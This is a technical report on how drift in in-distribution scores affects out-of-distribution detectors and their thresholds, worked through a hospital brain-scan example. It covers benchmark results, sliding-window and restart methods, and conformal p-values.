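The average TPR has fallen by less than 6 points. A drop of 0.85 in every ID score would have produced the same average, with the loss spread evenly. Here, the older patients' TPR has fallen by 58 points, and they make up about a third of the ID scans that the detector rejects.

The smaller a group is, the less its rejected scans lower the average TPR. If a group made up 1% of the ID scans and the detector rejected every one of them, the average TPR would fall from 83.6% to 82.8%. That is a smaller fall than in the simulated drift, even though the group would get no automatic diagnoses.

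Research on related systems makes this concern plausible. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) studied classifiers that decline to answer when their confidence is low. Declining generally raised average accuracy on the remaining answers but could widen the accuracy gaps between groups. The paper measured accuracy on accepted inputs and left unequal acceptance rates to future work. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) argues that a confidence threshold rejects the smallest groups most often because a model has less data on them and is less confident about them. A detector's score need not behave like that confidence, so neither paper shows how large the gap would be for OOD detection.

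The affected group may also be one the hospital does not record. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) searched for groups on which a medical model performed unusually well or badly. Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across the groups it found, although differences in how common the disease was may explain part of that range. For predictions of cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, accuracy in the worst group differed from the average by 26 points. Among the groups defined by recorded information, the largest disparity was for Black patients, for whom accuracy was 3 points below average. These figures measure a classifier's accuracy, not a detector's TPR, but they show how much a breakdown by the usual categories can miss.

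### The share of strange scans among those accepted

A patient who receives an automatic diagnosis may want to know how likely it is that the scan was one the classifier could not handle. The FPR does not answer this question, because it is a share of the OOD scans. The answer is the OOD share among accepted scans, or contamination:

contamination = γ × FPR / ( γ × FPR + (1 − γ) × TPR )

ID drift affects this formula through the TPR. Before the simulated drift, the detector accepts 10 OOD scans and 669 ID scans out of every thousand, so contamination is 10/679, or 1.47%. After the drift, it accepts 10 and 643, and contamination is 1.53%. If the TPR fell to 50%, contamination would be 10/410, or 2.4%. If the ID mean were −5, the detector would accept 5% of both ID and OOD scans, and contamination would be 20%, the same as the OOD share of the incoming scans.

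The same number of OOD scans get through in all these cases. Contamination rises because the detector accepts fewer ID scans. The hospital gets no more wrong diagnoses of OOD scans than before, but each automatic diagnosis is somewhat less trustworthy, and a doctor who learned to rely on these diagnoses before the drift would now rely on them too much.

An operator could limit contamination instead of the FPR, but the threshold would then depend on the ID scores and would move when they drift. Suppose the ID mean falls to 3 and the hospital wants to keep contamination at 1.47%. The threshold would have to rise from 1.58 to about 2.3, where the FPR is 3.4% and the TPR is 57%, down from 64% at the old threshold. The hospital would therefore reject even more of the ID scans.

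### The same result in statistics and radar

Statisticians call this problem Neyman–Pearson classification. The aim is to make as few errors as possible on one class while keeping the error rate on the other within a limit. In the hospital example, the limit applies to the OOD class. Work in this field usually calls that class 0 and its error rate the type I error, which here is the FPR.

*Neyman-Pearson Classification under High-Dimensional Settings* (2015) gives the ideal threshold as the (1 − α) quantile of the class-0 scores, the same result as above. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) estimates it by picking one score from a sorted, held-back class-0 sample. With 100 OOD scores, a 5% limit on the false positive rate and a 20% allowed chance of exceeding that limit, the rule selects the third-highest score. This choice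 doesn't depend on the class-1 scores, so the threshold is as insensitive to ID drift as FSAT's. But the rule assumes one fixed, independent sample, and its guarantee does not cover a threshold that the operator recomputes after every scan.

Radar engineers use a similar idea when they look for an aircraft's echo against background noise. *Direction of Arrival Estimation with Virtual Antenna Array* (2025) describes a common method that averages the signal in M neighbouring cells to estimate the noise, then multiplies the average by a factor a:

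a = M × ( P^(−1/M) − 1 )

P is the false-alarm probability the engineer will accept. With 56 cells, as in that paper, and P at 5%, a is 3.08, so a cell counts as a target when its signal exceeds about three times the average noise. The formula does not include the strength of the aircraft's echo, so if aircraft become harder to see, the radar misses more of them while its false-alarm rate stays the same.

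Radar engineers use the term "constant false alarm rate" for an FPR that stays the same whatever the unknown properties of the noise, such as its variance (*CFARnet*, 2022). Achieving this takes careful design. The hospital equivalent would be a detector whose FPR stayed the same under OOD drift. ID drift corresponds to a change in the radar targets, which leaves the FPR the same without any special design.

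### Conditions for the result

For the FPR to hold, the distribution of OOD scores has to stay the same, at least around the threshold. Kalan, Neugut and colleagues (2025), in *Neyman-Pearson Classification under Both Null and Alternative Distributions Shift*, point out that when data from one setting are used in another, a classifier that meets the error limit in the old setting need not meet it in the new one if class 0 differs between the two. The earlier theory they build on avoided this problem by letting only class 1 change. If a new scanner raised every score by half a unit, ID and OOD alike, the FPR at the old threshold would go from 5% to 6.4%. Yamada and colleagues changed only the OOD data in their drift experiments, on the grounds that changes in the ID data do not affect the FPR. They list covariate shifts, such as noise and changes in resolution, as future work. The next section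 looks at evidence on whether OOD scores stay fixed when real ID scores drift.

The scoring function must not change either. Retraining the classifier can alter the score of every scan, including OOD scans that look the same as before. The score can also change less obviously, for example if the software subtracts the average score of all recent scans from each new one to make different months comparable. If the mean ID score then falls from 5.5 to 3, this average falls by 2, and every adjusted score is 2 higher than it would otherwise have been. At the old threshold, the FPR rises from 5% to nearly 13%, although neither the OOD scans nor their original scores have changed. FSAT would eventually raise its threshold, but only after the doctor had labelled enough newly scored OOD scans.

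The ID data can also affect the best threshold less directly. Kalan and colleagues explain that the best possible score is based on the ratio of the two classes' probability densities. If the ID distribution changes, the best score changes too, and its best threshold may be different. The invariance of λ* applies only to a single fixed score, even if that score is no longer the best one.

The doctor's labels have to be correct. Suppose the doctor wrongly marks 1% of ID scans as OOD. In every thousand scans, 8 ID scans are then counted with the 200 real OOD ones, and most of those 8 have high scores. With enough labels, and leaving aside the confidence margin, the threshold would settle near 3.0 instead of 1.58. The true FPR would be 2.3% and the TPR 73%. Yao, Rava and colleagues (2021) found the same pattern for Neyman–Pearson classifiers in *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision*.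 In one of their examples, 15% of the data labelled class 0 really belongs to class 1, and the threshold rises to 2.52. Calculating from their distributions gives a true type I error of 0.6% instead of 5%, and power of 30% instead of 64%.

These labelling errors also make the threshold depend on ID drift, because some ID scores are now part of the supposed OOD sample. If m is the fraction of that sample that is really ID, the threshold settles where

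FPR = (α − m × TPR) / (1 − m)

When the TPR falls, the FPR rises. In the example with 1% of ID scans mislabelled, a fall in the ID mean from 5.5 to 0 would lower the threshold from 3.0 to 2.0 and raise the true FPR from 2.3% to 4.0%, which is still within the limit.

Mistaking OOD scans for ID ones is more dangerous than the reverse. If these mistakes were random, the sample of OOD scans would be smaller but still representative. But the doctor is more likely to miss OOD scans that look ordinary, and those probably have high scores. If the doctor missed half of the OOD scans that score above zero, the procedure would settle at a true FPR of 9.5% while estimating it at 5%. Yamada and colleagues assume expert labels and name noisy feedback as a limitation of their method.

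Finally, the hospital has to keep the same definition of ID, because moving Alzheimer's scans from ID to OOD, as in the earlier example, changes the OOD distribution. Less formal changes can do the same. If doctors gradually begin to mark blurred scans of healthy brains as OOD, those scans will count towards the FPR instead of the TPR. The apparent drift in the ID scans would then also be a change in the OOD class, and the threshold would move.

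## How in-distribution scores drift in practice

The simulated drift lowered the mean ID score by an eighth of a standard deviation. Blur, noise or a change of style can lower it by several times that much. These often affect OOD images too, and then the FPR may change along with the TPR.

### From a blurred photograph to a lower score

A classifier turns an image into a list of numbers, its features, and then turns the features into one number per class, a logit. The probability of class k comes from the logits f:

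p_k = exp(f_k) / Σ_j exp(f_j)

Suppose a classifier for dogs, cats and trucks gives a sharp photograph of a dog logits of 7, 4 and 3. Their exponentials are about 1,097, 55 and 20, which add up to 1,171, so the probability of "dog" is 94%. Blur removes the texture of the fur, which weakens the features that respond to it. If the logits become 3, 1 and 2, the exponentials add up to only 30 and the probability of "dog" is 67%. The classifier still gives the right answer, but a detector that thresholds the highest class probability at 80% now rejects the photograph.

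Another common score, energy, is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the logits. Here it falls from 7.1 to 3.4. The two scores don't always drift together. If blur lowered all three logits by 4, the probability of "dog" would stay at 94%, because it depends only on the differences between logits, while the energy score would fall by 4.

Distance-based scores compare the features with those of the training images. Guglielmo and Masana (2026), in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give the formula for one based on the Mahalanobis distance:

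score = max over classes c of −(a − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ_c)

Here a is the image's list of features, μ_c is the average for class c, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much the features normally vary within a class. Suppose there are two uncorrelated features, texture and outline. Training photographs of dogs average 3.5 for texture and 3 for outline, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5. A sharp dog at (4, 3) has a squared distance of 0.25. The blurred dog at (1, 2) has

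(2.5 / 1)² + (1 / 0.5)² = 6.25 + 4 = 10.25

If "dog" is still the nearest class, the score falls from −0.25 to −10.25. The outline moved by only one unit, but that change accounts for 4 of the 10.25 because outlines vary little among the training dogs. A cartoon of a dog might keep its outline at 3 but lose nearly all its texture. With a texture of 0.5, it would score −9.

The size of the drift also depends on which network layer supplies the features. In *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that random noise degraded the separation between ID and OOD images mostly in the deeper layers, while defocus blur degraded it mostly in the early ones.

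A blurred dog and an unknown animal can get similar scores for different reasons. Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues (2025) argue in *COOkeD* that a classifier trained on a fixed set of classes generalises poorly beyond its training images, so a detector built on it struggles to tell a known class in new conditions from a new class.

### Benchmarks that change only the ID images

A full-spectrum benchmark counts covariate-shifted images of known classes as ID. Zhang and colleagues built theirs on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. To 45,000 ordinary test images they add three sets of shifted ones:

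- ImageNet-C contains corrupted photographs. There are 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and snow, at five levels of severity, and the benchmark uses 10,000 images drawn evenly from the 75 combinations.
- ImageNet-R shows the known classes in other styles.
- ImageNet-V2 is a fresh sample of photographs, which classifiers find harder than the originals.

The OOD images and λ* are the same as in the standard benchmark, so comparing the two benchmarks isolates ID drift.

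Zhang and colleagues concluded that the full-spectrum setting is a serious challenge for every current method. Guglielmo and Masana report results in both settings for about twenty detectors, and one of their metrics is "FPR at 95% TPR". Zhang and colleagues treat OOD as positive, so in their suite this metric equals what this report calls 1 − TPR at an FPR of 5%.

Guglielmo and Masana's figures seem to follow the same convention, judging by the energy scores they report. ID images have a mean score of 17.16 and a standard deviation of 4.38. Images from iNaturalist, a set of plant and animal photographs used as OOD data, have a mean of 11.39 and a standard deviation of 1.77. If both sets of scores were normally distributed, a threshold that accepted 5% of the iNaturalist images would reject 26% of the ID images, while one that accepted 95% of the ID images would also accept 79% of the iNaturalist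 images. The published figure is 31%, which is much closer to 26% than to 79%.

The table uses that reading. Its first four columns of figures are published results averaged over five OOD sets, and the last is calculated as explained below.

| Score | AUROC, ordinary ID | AUROC, full-spectrum | TPR at 5% FPR, ordinary ID | TPR at 5% FPR, full-spectrum | TPR at 5% FPR, shifted ID only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
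| Highest class probability | 82% | 68% | 43% | 28% | 14% |
| Energy | 84% | 67% | 50% | 31% | 15% |
| GradNorm (size of gradients) | 83% | 75% | 40% | 30% | 22% |
| Nearest neighbours | 83% | 66% | 51% | 33% | 17% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 67% | 59% | 28% | 19% | 11% |
| ViM (distance and logits) | 84% | 69% | 57% | 37% | 20% |

The full-spectrum figures understate the drift because they pool shifted images with ordinary ones. At a fixed threshold, the pooled TPR is the weighted average of the two groups' TPRs. The weights follow from the number of images in each set. Noda, Miyai and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models*, list 30,000 images from ImageNet-R and 10,000 from ImageNet-V2, so with the 10,000 from ImageNet-C there are 50,000 shifted images and 45,000 ordinary ones. For the energy score,

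31.2% = (45/95) × 49.5% + (50/95) × TPR_shifted

which gives a TPR of about 15% for the shifted images. A threshold that accepts half of the ordinary images accepts about one in seven of the shifted ones.

The AUROC averages in the same way. For the energy score it is about 51% on the shifted images alone, so a shifted image of a known class is about as likely to score below a random OOD image as above it. The AUROC is about 36% against SSB-hard, an OOD set whose categories are close to the known ones, so the detector usually rates the shifted ID images there as less familiar than the OOD images.

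If the energy scores were normally distributed and their spread unchanged, these falls would correspond to a drop of about one standard deviation in the mean ID score, eight times the drift in the earlier simulation. In the running example, a drop of that size would lower the mean from 5.5 to 1.5 and the TPR from 84% to 49%.

A deployed detector may receive a far smaller share of shifted images than the benchmark contains. If shifted images made up a tenth of the ID inputs, the energy score's TPR would fall from 49.5% to 46%. The drop is larger when they make up most of the inputs. In ImageNet-200, a smaller, 200-class version of the benchmark, the 30,000 restyled images outnumber the ordinary ones by at least three to one, and the energy score's TPR at 5% FPR falls from 55% to 20%.

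Most of the shifted images in the larger benchmark are also of a kind that hospitals won't encounter, since 60% are restyled, for example as cartoons. The fall in TPR may also overstate the practical loss, because the classifier would mislabel some of the rejected images. When a doctor reads those images, they correct an error rather than repeat a correct answer.

### Benchmarks that change both classes

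Noda and colleagues objected that full-spectrum benchmarks change the appearance of ID images without matching changes to the OOD images. Their alternative starts from ImageNet-X, which splits ImageNet into 500 ID and 500 OOD classes and separates closely related classes, such as Dalmatians (ID) and Great Pyrenees (OOD). ImageNet-FS-X then adds corrupted, restyled and resampled images to both sets, so that about half of each set is shifted.

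In a test of nine detectors built on CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, every detector's AUROC fell, by between 3.7 and 7.3 points. The best detector, NegPrompt, fell from 81% to 75%. The ranking of the detectors hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.90 between the two benchmarks.

These drops are smaller than the 8 to 17 points in the full-spectrum table, but the models and OOD classes differ, so we can't conclude that joint shifts do less harm. The pooled AUROC also combines four kinds of pairs, because the ID image and the OOD image can each be ordinary or shifted. A detector could lose most of its accuracy on pairs of a shifted ID image and an ordinary OOD image, and we couldn't tell from the average.

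Noda and colleagues conclude that detectors tuned on a few labelled examples lose more performance than untuned ones, because tuning makes them depend on how the training images look. The evidence for this is thin, since the average fall was 5.9 points for tuned detectors and 5.3 for untuned ones, and the untuned detector CLIPN-A had the largest single fall.

Lee and colleagues measured a harsher joint shift by applying the same 15 corruptions to both ID and OOD images, always at the highest of the five severities. Their experiment imitates a stream of inputs from one environment. For example, a self-driving car may encounter an unfamiliar type of vehicle but not a medical scan, and fog affects its images of both familiar and unfamiliar vehicles.

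The images arrive in batches of 200, half ID and half OOD, with 100 batches in each test. In the main experiments, each stream has one source of OOD images and one type of corruption. The detector receives no labels, keeps only a small memory and cannot change the classifier. Lee and colleagues designed this setting for their own method, which adjusts its score as the stream changes, and also ran 19 existing detectors on it. The table gives the AUROC for some of these, averaged over five OOD sets.

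| Score | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, corrupted | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 87% | 73% | 75% | 62% |
| Energy | 86% | 76% | 77% | 64% |
| GradNorm | 57% | 77% | 44% | 51% |
| Nearest neighbours | 76% | 38% | 81% | 65% |
| Mahalanobis distance, one layer | 81% | 26% | 70% | 59% |
| ViM | 88% | 30% | 76% | 63% |

On ImageNet, the average AUROC of the eleven detectors that rely on information from the training set fell from 84% to 51%, about chance level. The average for the eight that do not rely on it fell from 82% to 77%. Results varied widely among the eleven, and several fell well below chance. With the Mahalanobis distance, a corrupted OOD image scores higher than a corrupted ID image about 74% of the time. If the scores were normally distributed with equal variance, a threshold with a 5% FPR would accept fewer than 1%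 of the ID images.

Lee and colleagues suggest that statistics from clean training images no longer match the corrupted inputs. The worked example is consistent with this, since a distance measured against clean dogs penalises blur heavily. But blur moves the OOD images too, so the mismatch explains why the two groups become harder to separate but doesn't explain why their order reverses. The reversal may be specific to the network. In the CIFAR-100 experiments, which used a different network, all 19 detectors stayed above 50% on average. With two transformer networks trained on CIFAR-100, the Mahalanobis score was already below 50% on clean images.

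Corruption doesn't harm every score. GradNorm's AUROC on ImageNet rose by 20 points, although it started from only 57%.

### Whether the false positive rate moves too

When conditions change for both classes, we cannot tell from the AUROC whether the OOD scores have moved. Each of three changes to the running example lowers the AUROC from 97% to 86%, but their effects at the old threshold of 1.58 differ greatly.

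| Change in mean scores | ID mean | OOD mean | FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 | −5 | 5% | 84% |
| Only ID scores fall | 1 | −5 | 5% | 44% |
| Only OOD scores rise | 5.5 | −0.5 | 30% | 84% |
| Both fall, ID further | −1 | −7 | 1.6% | 26% |

The AUROC depends on how the two classes score relative to each other, while the error rates depend on where each class's scores lie relative to the threshold. The FPR could therefore have risen, fallen or stayed the same in the experiments by Lee and colleagues. They also calculated their metrics, including the FPR at 95% TPR, separately for each batch and then averaged them. Each batch gets its own threshold, so shifting every score in a batch by the same amount wouldn't change the results. The ImageNet-FS-X results are AUROCs, so they can't show whether the FPR changed either.

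In the hospital, a change in the mix of healthy and Alzheimer's patients can shift the ID scores alone, while a new scanner also changes the tumour scans. A new group of patients would shift only the ID scores if none of them had tumours or other unfamiliar conditions. But if older patients began to attend in larger numbers, some would have tumours, and their scans might differ from those of younger tumour patients.

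Full-spectrum benchmarks measure the effect of changing only the ID images, and the corruption experiments measure the effect of changing ID and OOD images together. But both use artificial mixtures of photographs, and neither measures the effect of a real patient group or scanner.

Wilds-FS-X, another benchmark by Noda and colleagues, comes closer to natural conditions. Its two parts are photographs of wild animals from automatic cameras, some at new locations, and satellite images of buildings and land, some from different years. Like a new scanner, a new camera location affects known and unknown classes alike, here by changing the background behind the animals. The AUROCs range from 58% to 79% on the animals and from 51% to 56% on the satellite images. The tasks are clearly hard, but without matching results for unshifted images we can't tell how much of the difficulty comes from the shift.

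Classification accuracies are available for both shifted and unshifted ID images, and they suggest that natural changes can be mild. All five CLIP classifiers were slightly more accurate on the shifted ID satellite images than on the unshifted ones, and so were four of the five on the animal images. This is only indirect evidence about the TPR, because a classifier can keep its accuracy while its scores drift, as with the blurred dog.

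Lee and colleagues also tested unequal shifts, using their own adaptive method. Its AUROC was 90% with ImageNet as ID and iNaturalist as OOD, both at the highest severity of corruption. When they kept the ID images at that severity and corrupted the OOD images less, the AUROC fell below 1%, which means the method separated the two groups almost perfectly but ranked them in reverse order. They suspect that the classifier was less confident about the badly corrupted ID images than about the mildly corrupted OOD ones, which would defeat the method's safeguard against such reversals.

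They consider such an unequal shift unlikely when both classes come from the same environment. That is plausible for a car in fog, but less so for a hospital. If a new scanner served only the memory clinic, where tumour scans are rare, most ID scans could change while most tumour scans still came from the old scanner.

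## What moving the threshold can and cannot recover

When ID scores drift, the threshold is the easiest part of the detector to change because it is a single number, whereas a new score may require retraining the classifier. How much a new threshold can recover depends on why the detector rejects ID scans.

### Caution and overlap

FSAT's confidence margin puts its threshold above λ*, so it rejects ID scans that score between the two. More OOD labels reduce this loss. FSAT also rejects ID scans that score at or below λ*. An operator who knew the OOD distribution exactly would reject them too, because they score in the same range as most OOD scans. Reducing this second loss would require a different score, because no threshold that meets the FPR limit can do it.

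In the simulated drift, the ID mean falls from 5.5 to 5 at input 50,000, when about 10,000 OOD scans have arrived. The table splits the loss using the margin from the 2024 experiments and a factor c of 1.24, its value at a 5% FPR. The figures are calculated from the stated distributions.

| Moment | Threshold | TPR | Lost to caution | Lost to overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just before the drift | 2.04 | 80.6% | 3.0% | 16.4% |
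| Just after the drift | 2.04 | 77.0% | 3.4% | 19.6% |
| Input 100,000 | 1.90 | 78.1% | 2.3% | 19.6% |
| Unlimited OOD labels | 1.58 | 80.4% | 0% | 19.6% |

The TPR drops by 3.6 points at once and then climbs by 1.1 points over the next 50,000 inputs. The climb only reflects the margin narrowing from 1.09 to 0.78 percentage points, although it looks like the gradual adaptation that Vishwakarma and colleagues expected from their method. Without any drift, the TPR would also have risen, from 80.6% to 81.6%, so the drift still lowers it by 3.5 points at input 100,000.

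The climb would also be hard to see in a single run. With 10,000 OOD scans and an audit probability of 20%, the estimated FPR has a standard error of roughly 0.4 points, and an error of that size shifts the TPR by about 1.5 points near this threshold. Averaging ten runs, as Vishwakarma and colleagues did, makes the trend easier to see.

The hospital would need about 100,000 OOD scans to bring the TPR within one point of 80.4%, which means half a million inputs at an OOD share of 20%. Extra audits would hardly help. Even if the doctor read every accepted scan, lowering c to 1, the TPR just after the drift would rise only from 77.0% to 77.4%. The operator could drop the margin and get a TPR of 80.4% on average, but the true FPR would then exceed the limit about half the time.

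With the proven margin, the 10,000 OOD scans collected by input 50,000 are too few to set a first usable threshold, so the TPR is zero before and after the drift. Most of the loss is due to caution, and the hospital can recover most of it by waiting.

### The price of restoring the old rate

Suppose the hospital planned its staffing around a TPR of 83.6% and wants that rate back. Leaving the margin aside, it has to lower the threshold from 1.58 to 1.08, the same amount by which the ID mean fell. This raises the FPR from 5% to 6.4%. FSAT would never make this change by itself, so the operator would have to raise the limit α.

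In every thousand scans, the doctor reads 26 fewer ID scans and the detector accepts about 3 more OOD scans. The hospital avoids about nine readings for each additional tumour scan that gets a wrong automatic diagnosis, before audits correct some of these diagnoses. With larger drifts, it avoids fewer readings per wrong diagnosis.

| Mean ID score | TPR at 5% FPR | Threshold that restores 83.6% | FPR at that threshold | ID readings saved per extra OOD scan accepted |
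|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80.4% | 1.08 | 6.4% | 9.2 |
| 3 | 63.9% | −0.92 | 15.4% | 7.6 |
| 0 | 34.7% | −3.92 | 39.4% | 5.7 |
| −5 | 5.0% | −8.92 | 83.6% | 4.0 |

In the last row, ID and OOD scans have the same score distribution, so the exchange rate is the ratio of ID to OOD scans in the stream, 800 to 200.

The TPR gained per added point of FPR is an average over the whole move, and the first step always gains the most. After the small drift, each added point of FPR raises TPR by 2.7 points just below a threshold of 1.58, but by only 2.0 points at 1.08. An operator might therefore restore part of the loss and accept the rest. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the harm of a missed tumour, which the drift has not changed. If that harm justified the 5% limit before the drift, a heavier workload for the doctor is a weak reason to abandon it.

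### Sliding windows and restarts

Vishwakarma and colleagues added two features to FSAT for changing conditions. With a sliding window, FSAT computes the estimate and the margin from only the most recent N_w scans that the doctor has labelled OOD. A restart empties the window and returns the threshold to its maximum, so the detector accepts no scans until it has collected enough new labels. They designed both features for OOD drift, where old labels describe a distribution that no longer exists.

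In their simulation of OOD drift, the ID mean stayed at 5.5 while the OOD mean rose from −6 to −5 at input 50,000. They also ran an experiment on images, with CIFAR-10 as the ID data and nearest-neighbour distance as the score. Up to input 50,000, the OOD images were a mixture of handwritten digits, house numbers and textures. After that, they came from TinyImageNet, Places365 and CIFAR-100, collections of everyday objects and scenes. They ran each experiment ten times.

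The windowed versions adapted faster than the version that kept every label. Smaller windows adapted faster but stayed further from the best TPR. The paper gives these results as curves, but the simulation's distributions are simple enough that we can use the average value of the estimates to calculate how long the FPR should stay over the limit.

| Labels used | FPR just after the OOD drift | Inputs until the FPR is back to 5% |
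|---|---|---|
| All | 6.5% | about 129,000 |
| Last 10,000 OOD scans | 6.5% | about 24,000 |
| Last 5,000 OOD scans | 5.9% | about 6,800 |

With all labels in use, the FPR would still be about 5.3% when the simulation ended at input 100,000. The smallest window recovers quickly because it discards old scans sooner and because its wider margin had kept the threshold higher from the start.

Vishwakarma and colleagues then tried restarting the method after it detected the change. A window without a restart still holds old scans for some time, which prolongs the violation. In the run with the median detection time, both the FPR and the TPR fell to zero after the restart and then recovered gradually. The version without a window took longer to detect the change, so it restarted late. The version with a 5,000-scan window restarted early but never got close to the best TPR. They judged a 10,000-scan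 window a good compromise.

Yamada and colleagues propose restarts for ASAT as well. An operator would monitor the FPR and restart the method when the rate changes. The guarantees for stationary data would then apply separately within each stable period.

### What these devices cost under in-distribution drift

Under ID drift the old OOD labels remain correct, so discarding them only widens the margin. The next table shows the TPR during the simulated ID drift for an operator who keeps every label, one who uses a 5,000-scan window, and one who restarts at input 50,000 without a window.

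| Input | All labels | 5,000-scan window | Restart at 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before 50,000 | 80.6% | 79.1% | 80.6% |
| Just after 50,000 | 77.0% | 75.3% | 0% |
| 55,000 | 77.2% | 75.3% | 65% |
| 75,000 | 77.7% | 75.3% | 75.3% |
| 100,000 | 78.1% | 75.3% | 77.0% |

With the window, the TPR stays at about 75% indefinitely, because the margin can never fall below its value for 5,000 scans. By input 100,000, the TPR is 2.7 points lower than it would be if every label were kept, which sends the doctor 22 more ID scans per thousand inputs. An operator worried about OOD drift may consider the faster response in the previous table worth the extra scans, but the doctor receives them even when nothing drifts.

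After a restart, the doctor must again read every scan, as at the start, until the detector has a usable threshold. The restarted detector catches up with the windowed one at input 75,000, when both have 5,000 OOD labels, but it is still behind at the end.

The FPR-based alarm in the 2024 method, which the next section examines, should not trigger a restart under ID drift, except by mistake. The greater risk is that an operator sees more scans being rejected, concludes that the detector is out of date and resets it by hand. The reset would take weeks of the doctor's time and eventually return the threshold to the same λ*.

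The margin also sets a minimum window size. The detector needs roughly 350 OOD scans to set a first usable threshold, so with a window that holds fewer, it would never accept a scan. Under the proven margin, even windows of 5,000 or 10,000 would keep the TPR at zero permanently. The theorem also does not directly cover windows, whatever their size, because its martingale is a running total that adds a term for each new OOD scan, while a window also drops terms.

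### Thresholds set from in-distribution data

If an operator instead sets the threshold for a 95% TPR, recalibrating on new ID scans after ID drift restores the TPR but raises the FPR.

The next table compares the two rules under the simulated ID drift and under OOD drift of the same size, in which the OOD mean rises from −5 to −4.5. It does not account for sampling error.

| Threshold set from | Class that drifts | FPR and TPR at the old threshold | FPR and TPR after recalibration |
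|---|---|---|---|
| OOD data, for 5% FPR | ID | 5.0%, 80.4% | 5.0%, 80.4% |
| OOD data, for 5% FPR | OOD | 6.4%, 83.6% | 5.0%, 80.4% |
| ID data, for 95% TPR | ID | 16.4%, 93.6% | 19.6%, 95.0% |
| ID data, for 95% TPR | OOD | 19.6%, 95.0% | 19.6%, 95.0% |

Recalibration changes the threshold only when the class that supplied the calibration data drifts. It then restores the controlled rate but makes the other rate worse. If the other class drifts, the uncontrolled rate gets worse immediately, and recalibration leaves the threshold unchanged. Either drift brings the two class means half a unit closer, so the four recalibrated detectors lie at only two points on a single ROC curve.

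Recalibrating on ID data has to correct for how the scans were labeled, because the doctor labels every rejected scan but only a sample of the accepted ones. Audited ID scans therefore need a weight of 1/p, just as audited OOD scans do in FSAT. Treating every accepted scan as ID would save labels, but the new sample would lack the ID scans that had scored below the old threshold, so rejecting its lowest 5% would push the threshold up. If we ignore the OOD scans among those accepted, each round would multiply the TPR by 0.95, leaving it at about 60% after nine rounds even without drift.

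### Conformal p-values

Conformal inference gives ID-based thresholds a guarantee that holds for finite samples and any score. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, apply it to outlier detection. The hospital sets aside n ID scans that it did not use to build the classifier or the score, and compares each new scan with them:

p = (1 + number of calibration scans scoring no higher than the new scan) ÷ (n + 1)

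Suppose n is 99 and three calibration scans score no higher than the new one. The p-value is 4/100, or 4%. If the hospital rejects scans with a p-value of 5% or less, this scan goes to the doctor.

The guarantee rests on exchangeability. If the new scan is ID and drawn independently from the same distribution as the calibration scans, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks. It has a 5% chance of taking one of the five lowest, so the detector accepts the scan with probability at least 95%. The guarantee does not depend on OOD scans, so it puts no limit on the FPR, and OOD drift cannot invalidate it.

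This probability is an average over calibration sets as well as new scans, but a hospital has only one calibration set. With 99 calibration scans, about 44% of possible sets would give a detector that rejects more than 5% of ID scans. Bates and colleagues therefore also construct more conservative p-values. With a probability of at least 1 − δ over the choice of calibration set, these are valid for all later ID scans and at every cut-off. FSAT's guarantee also allows a failure probability δ and covers many thresholds at once. But the conservative p-values use one fixed calibration set, whereas FSAT's margin allows for an estimate that changes after every scan.

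ID drift breaks exchangeability. With a large calibration set collected before the simulated drift, 6.4% of ID scans taken after it would get a p-value of 5% or less. If the ID mean fell to 3, that share would be 15.4%. The p-values would still look like precise probabilities, which could make the mistake harder to spot than it would be with an arbitrary threshold. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026) point out in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* that data collected over time often violate exchangeability even without a distinct shift, because neighbouring observations depend on one another.

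### Reweighting the calibration scans

If the hospital knows how its patients have changed, it can sometimes repair the p-values without collecting a new calibration set. Each calibration scan gets a weight w(x), the ratio of its probability density in the new ID population to that in the old one. *ConfHit* (2026) gives the resulting formula, due to Jin and Candès:

p_w = (w_new + total weight of calibration scans scoring no higher than the new scan) ÷ (w_new + total weight of all calibration scans)

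Suppose patients over 80 used to make up 10% of the ID population and now make up 20%, while the scans within each age group look the same as before. Older patients' scans get a weight of 0.2/0.1, or 2, and the others get 0.8/0.9, or 0.89. The calibration set has 10 scans from older patients and 89 from the rest. A new scan from an older patient scores at least as high as four of them, three from older patients and one from a younger patient. Without weights, its p-value is 5/100, or 5%, and the hospital rejects it. With weights, it is

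(2 + 3 × 2 + 0.89) / (2 + 10 × 2 + 89 × 0.89) = 8.89 / 101.1 = 8.8%

and the hospital accepts it.

Reweighting helps only if the calibration set already contains scans like the new ones. If a new scanner's images look different from every scan in that set, no weights can make the old scans represent them. The hospital also has to know or estimate the weights. Even with perfect weights, reweighting restores the TPR the same way any other recalibration does, by accepting more low-scoring scans, some of which will be OOD.

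Many users of conformal p-values want to control the false discovery rate instead, which is the expected share of flagged scans that are ID. Of every thousand scans, the detector flags 40 ID scans and 167 OOD scans at the 95%-TPR threshold, so 19% of the flagged scans are ID. After the simulated drift, it flags 51 ID scans and the same 167 OOD scans, which raises the share to 24%.

The usual way to limit the false discovery rate to α is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the m p-values in a batch, finds the largest k for which the kth smallest is at most kα/m, and flags the k scans with the smallest p-values. Hennhöfer and colleagues demonstrate it on space shuttle sensor data. With 1,000 calibration points and a limit of 20%, the false discovery rate was 18% and the detector missed 1% of the anomalies, which is an FPR of 1% in the terms used here.

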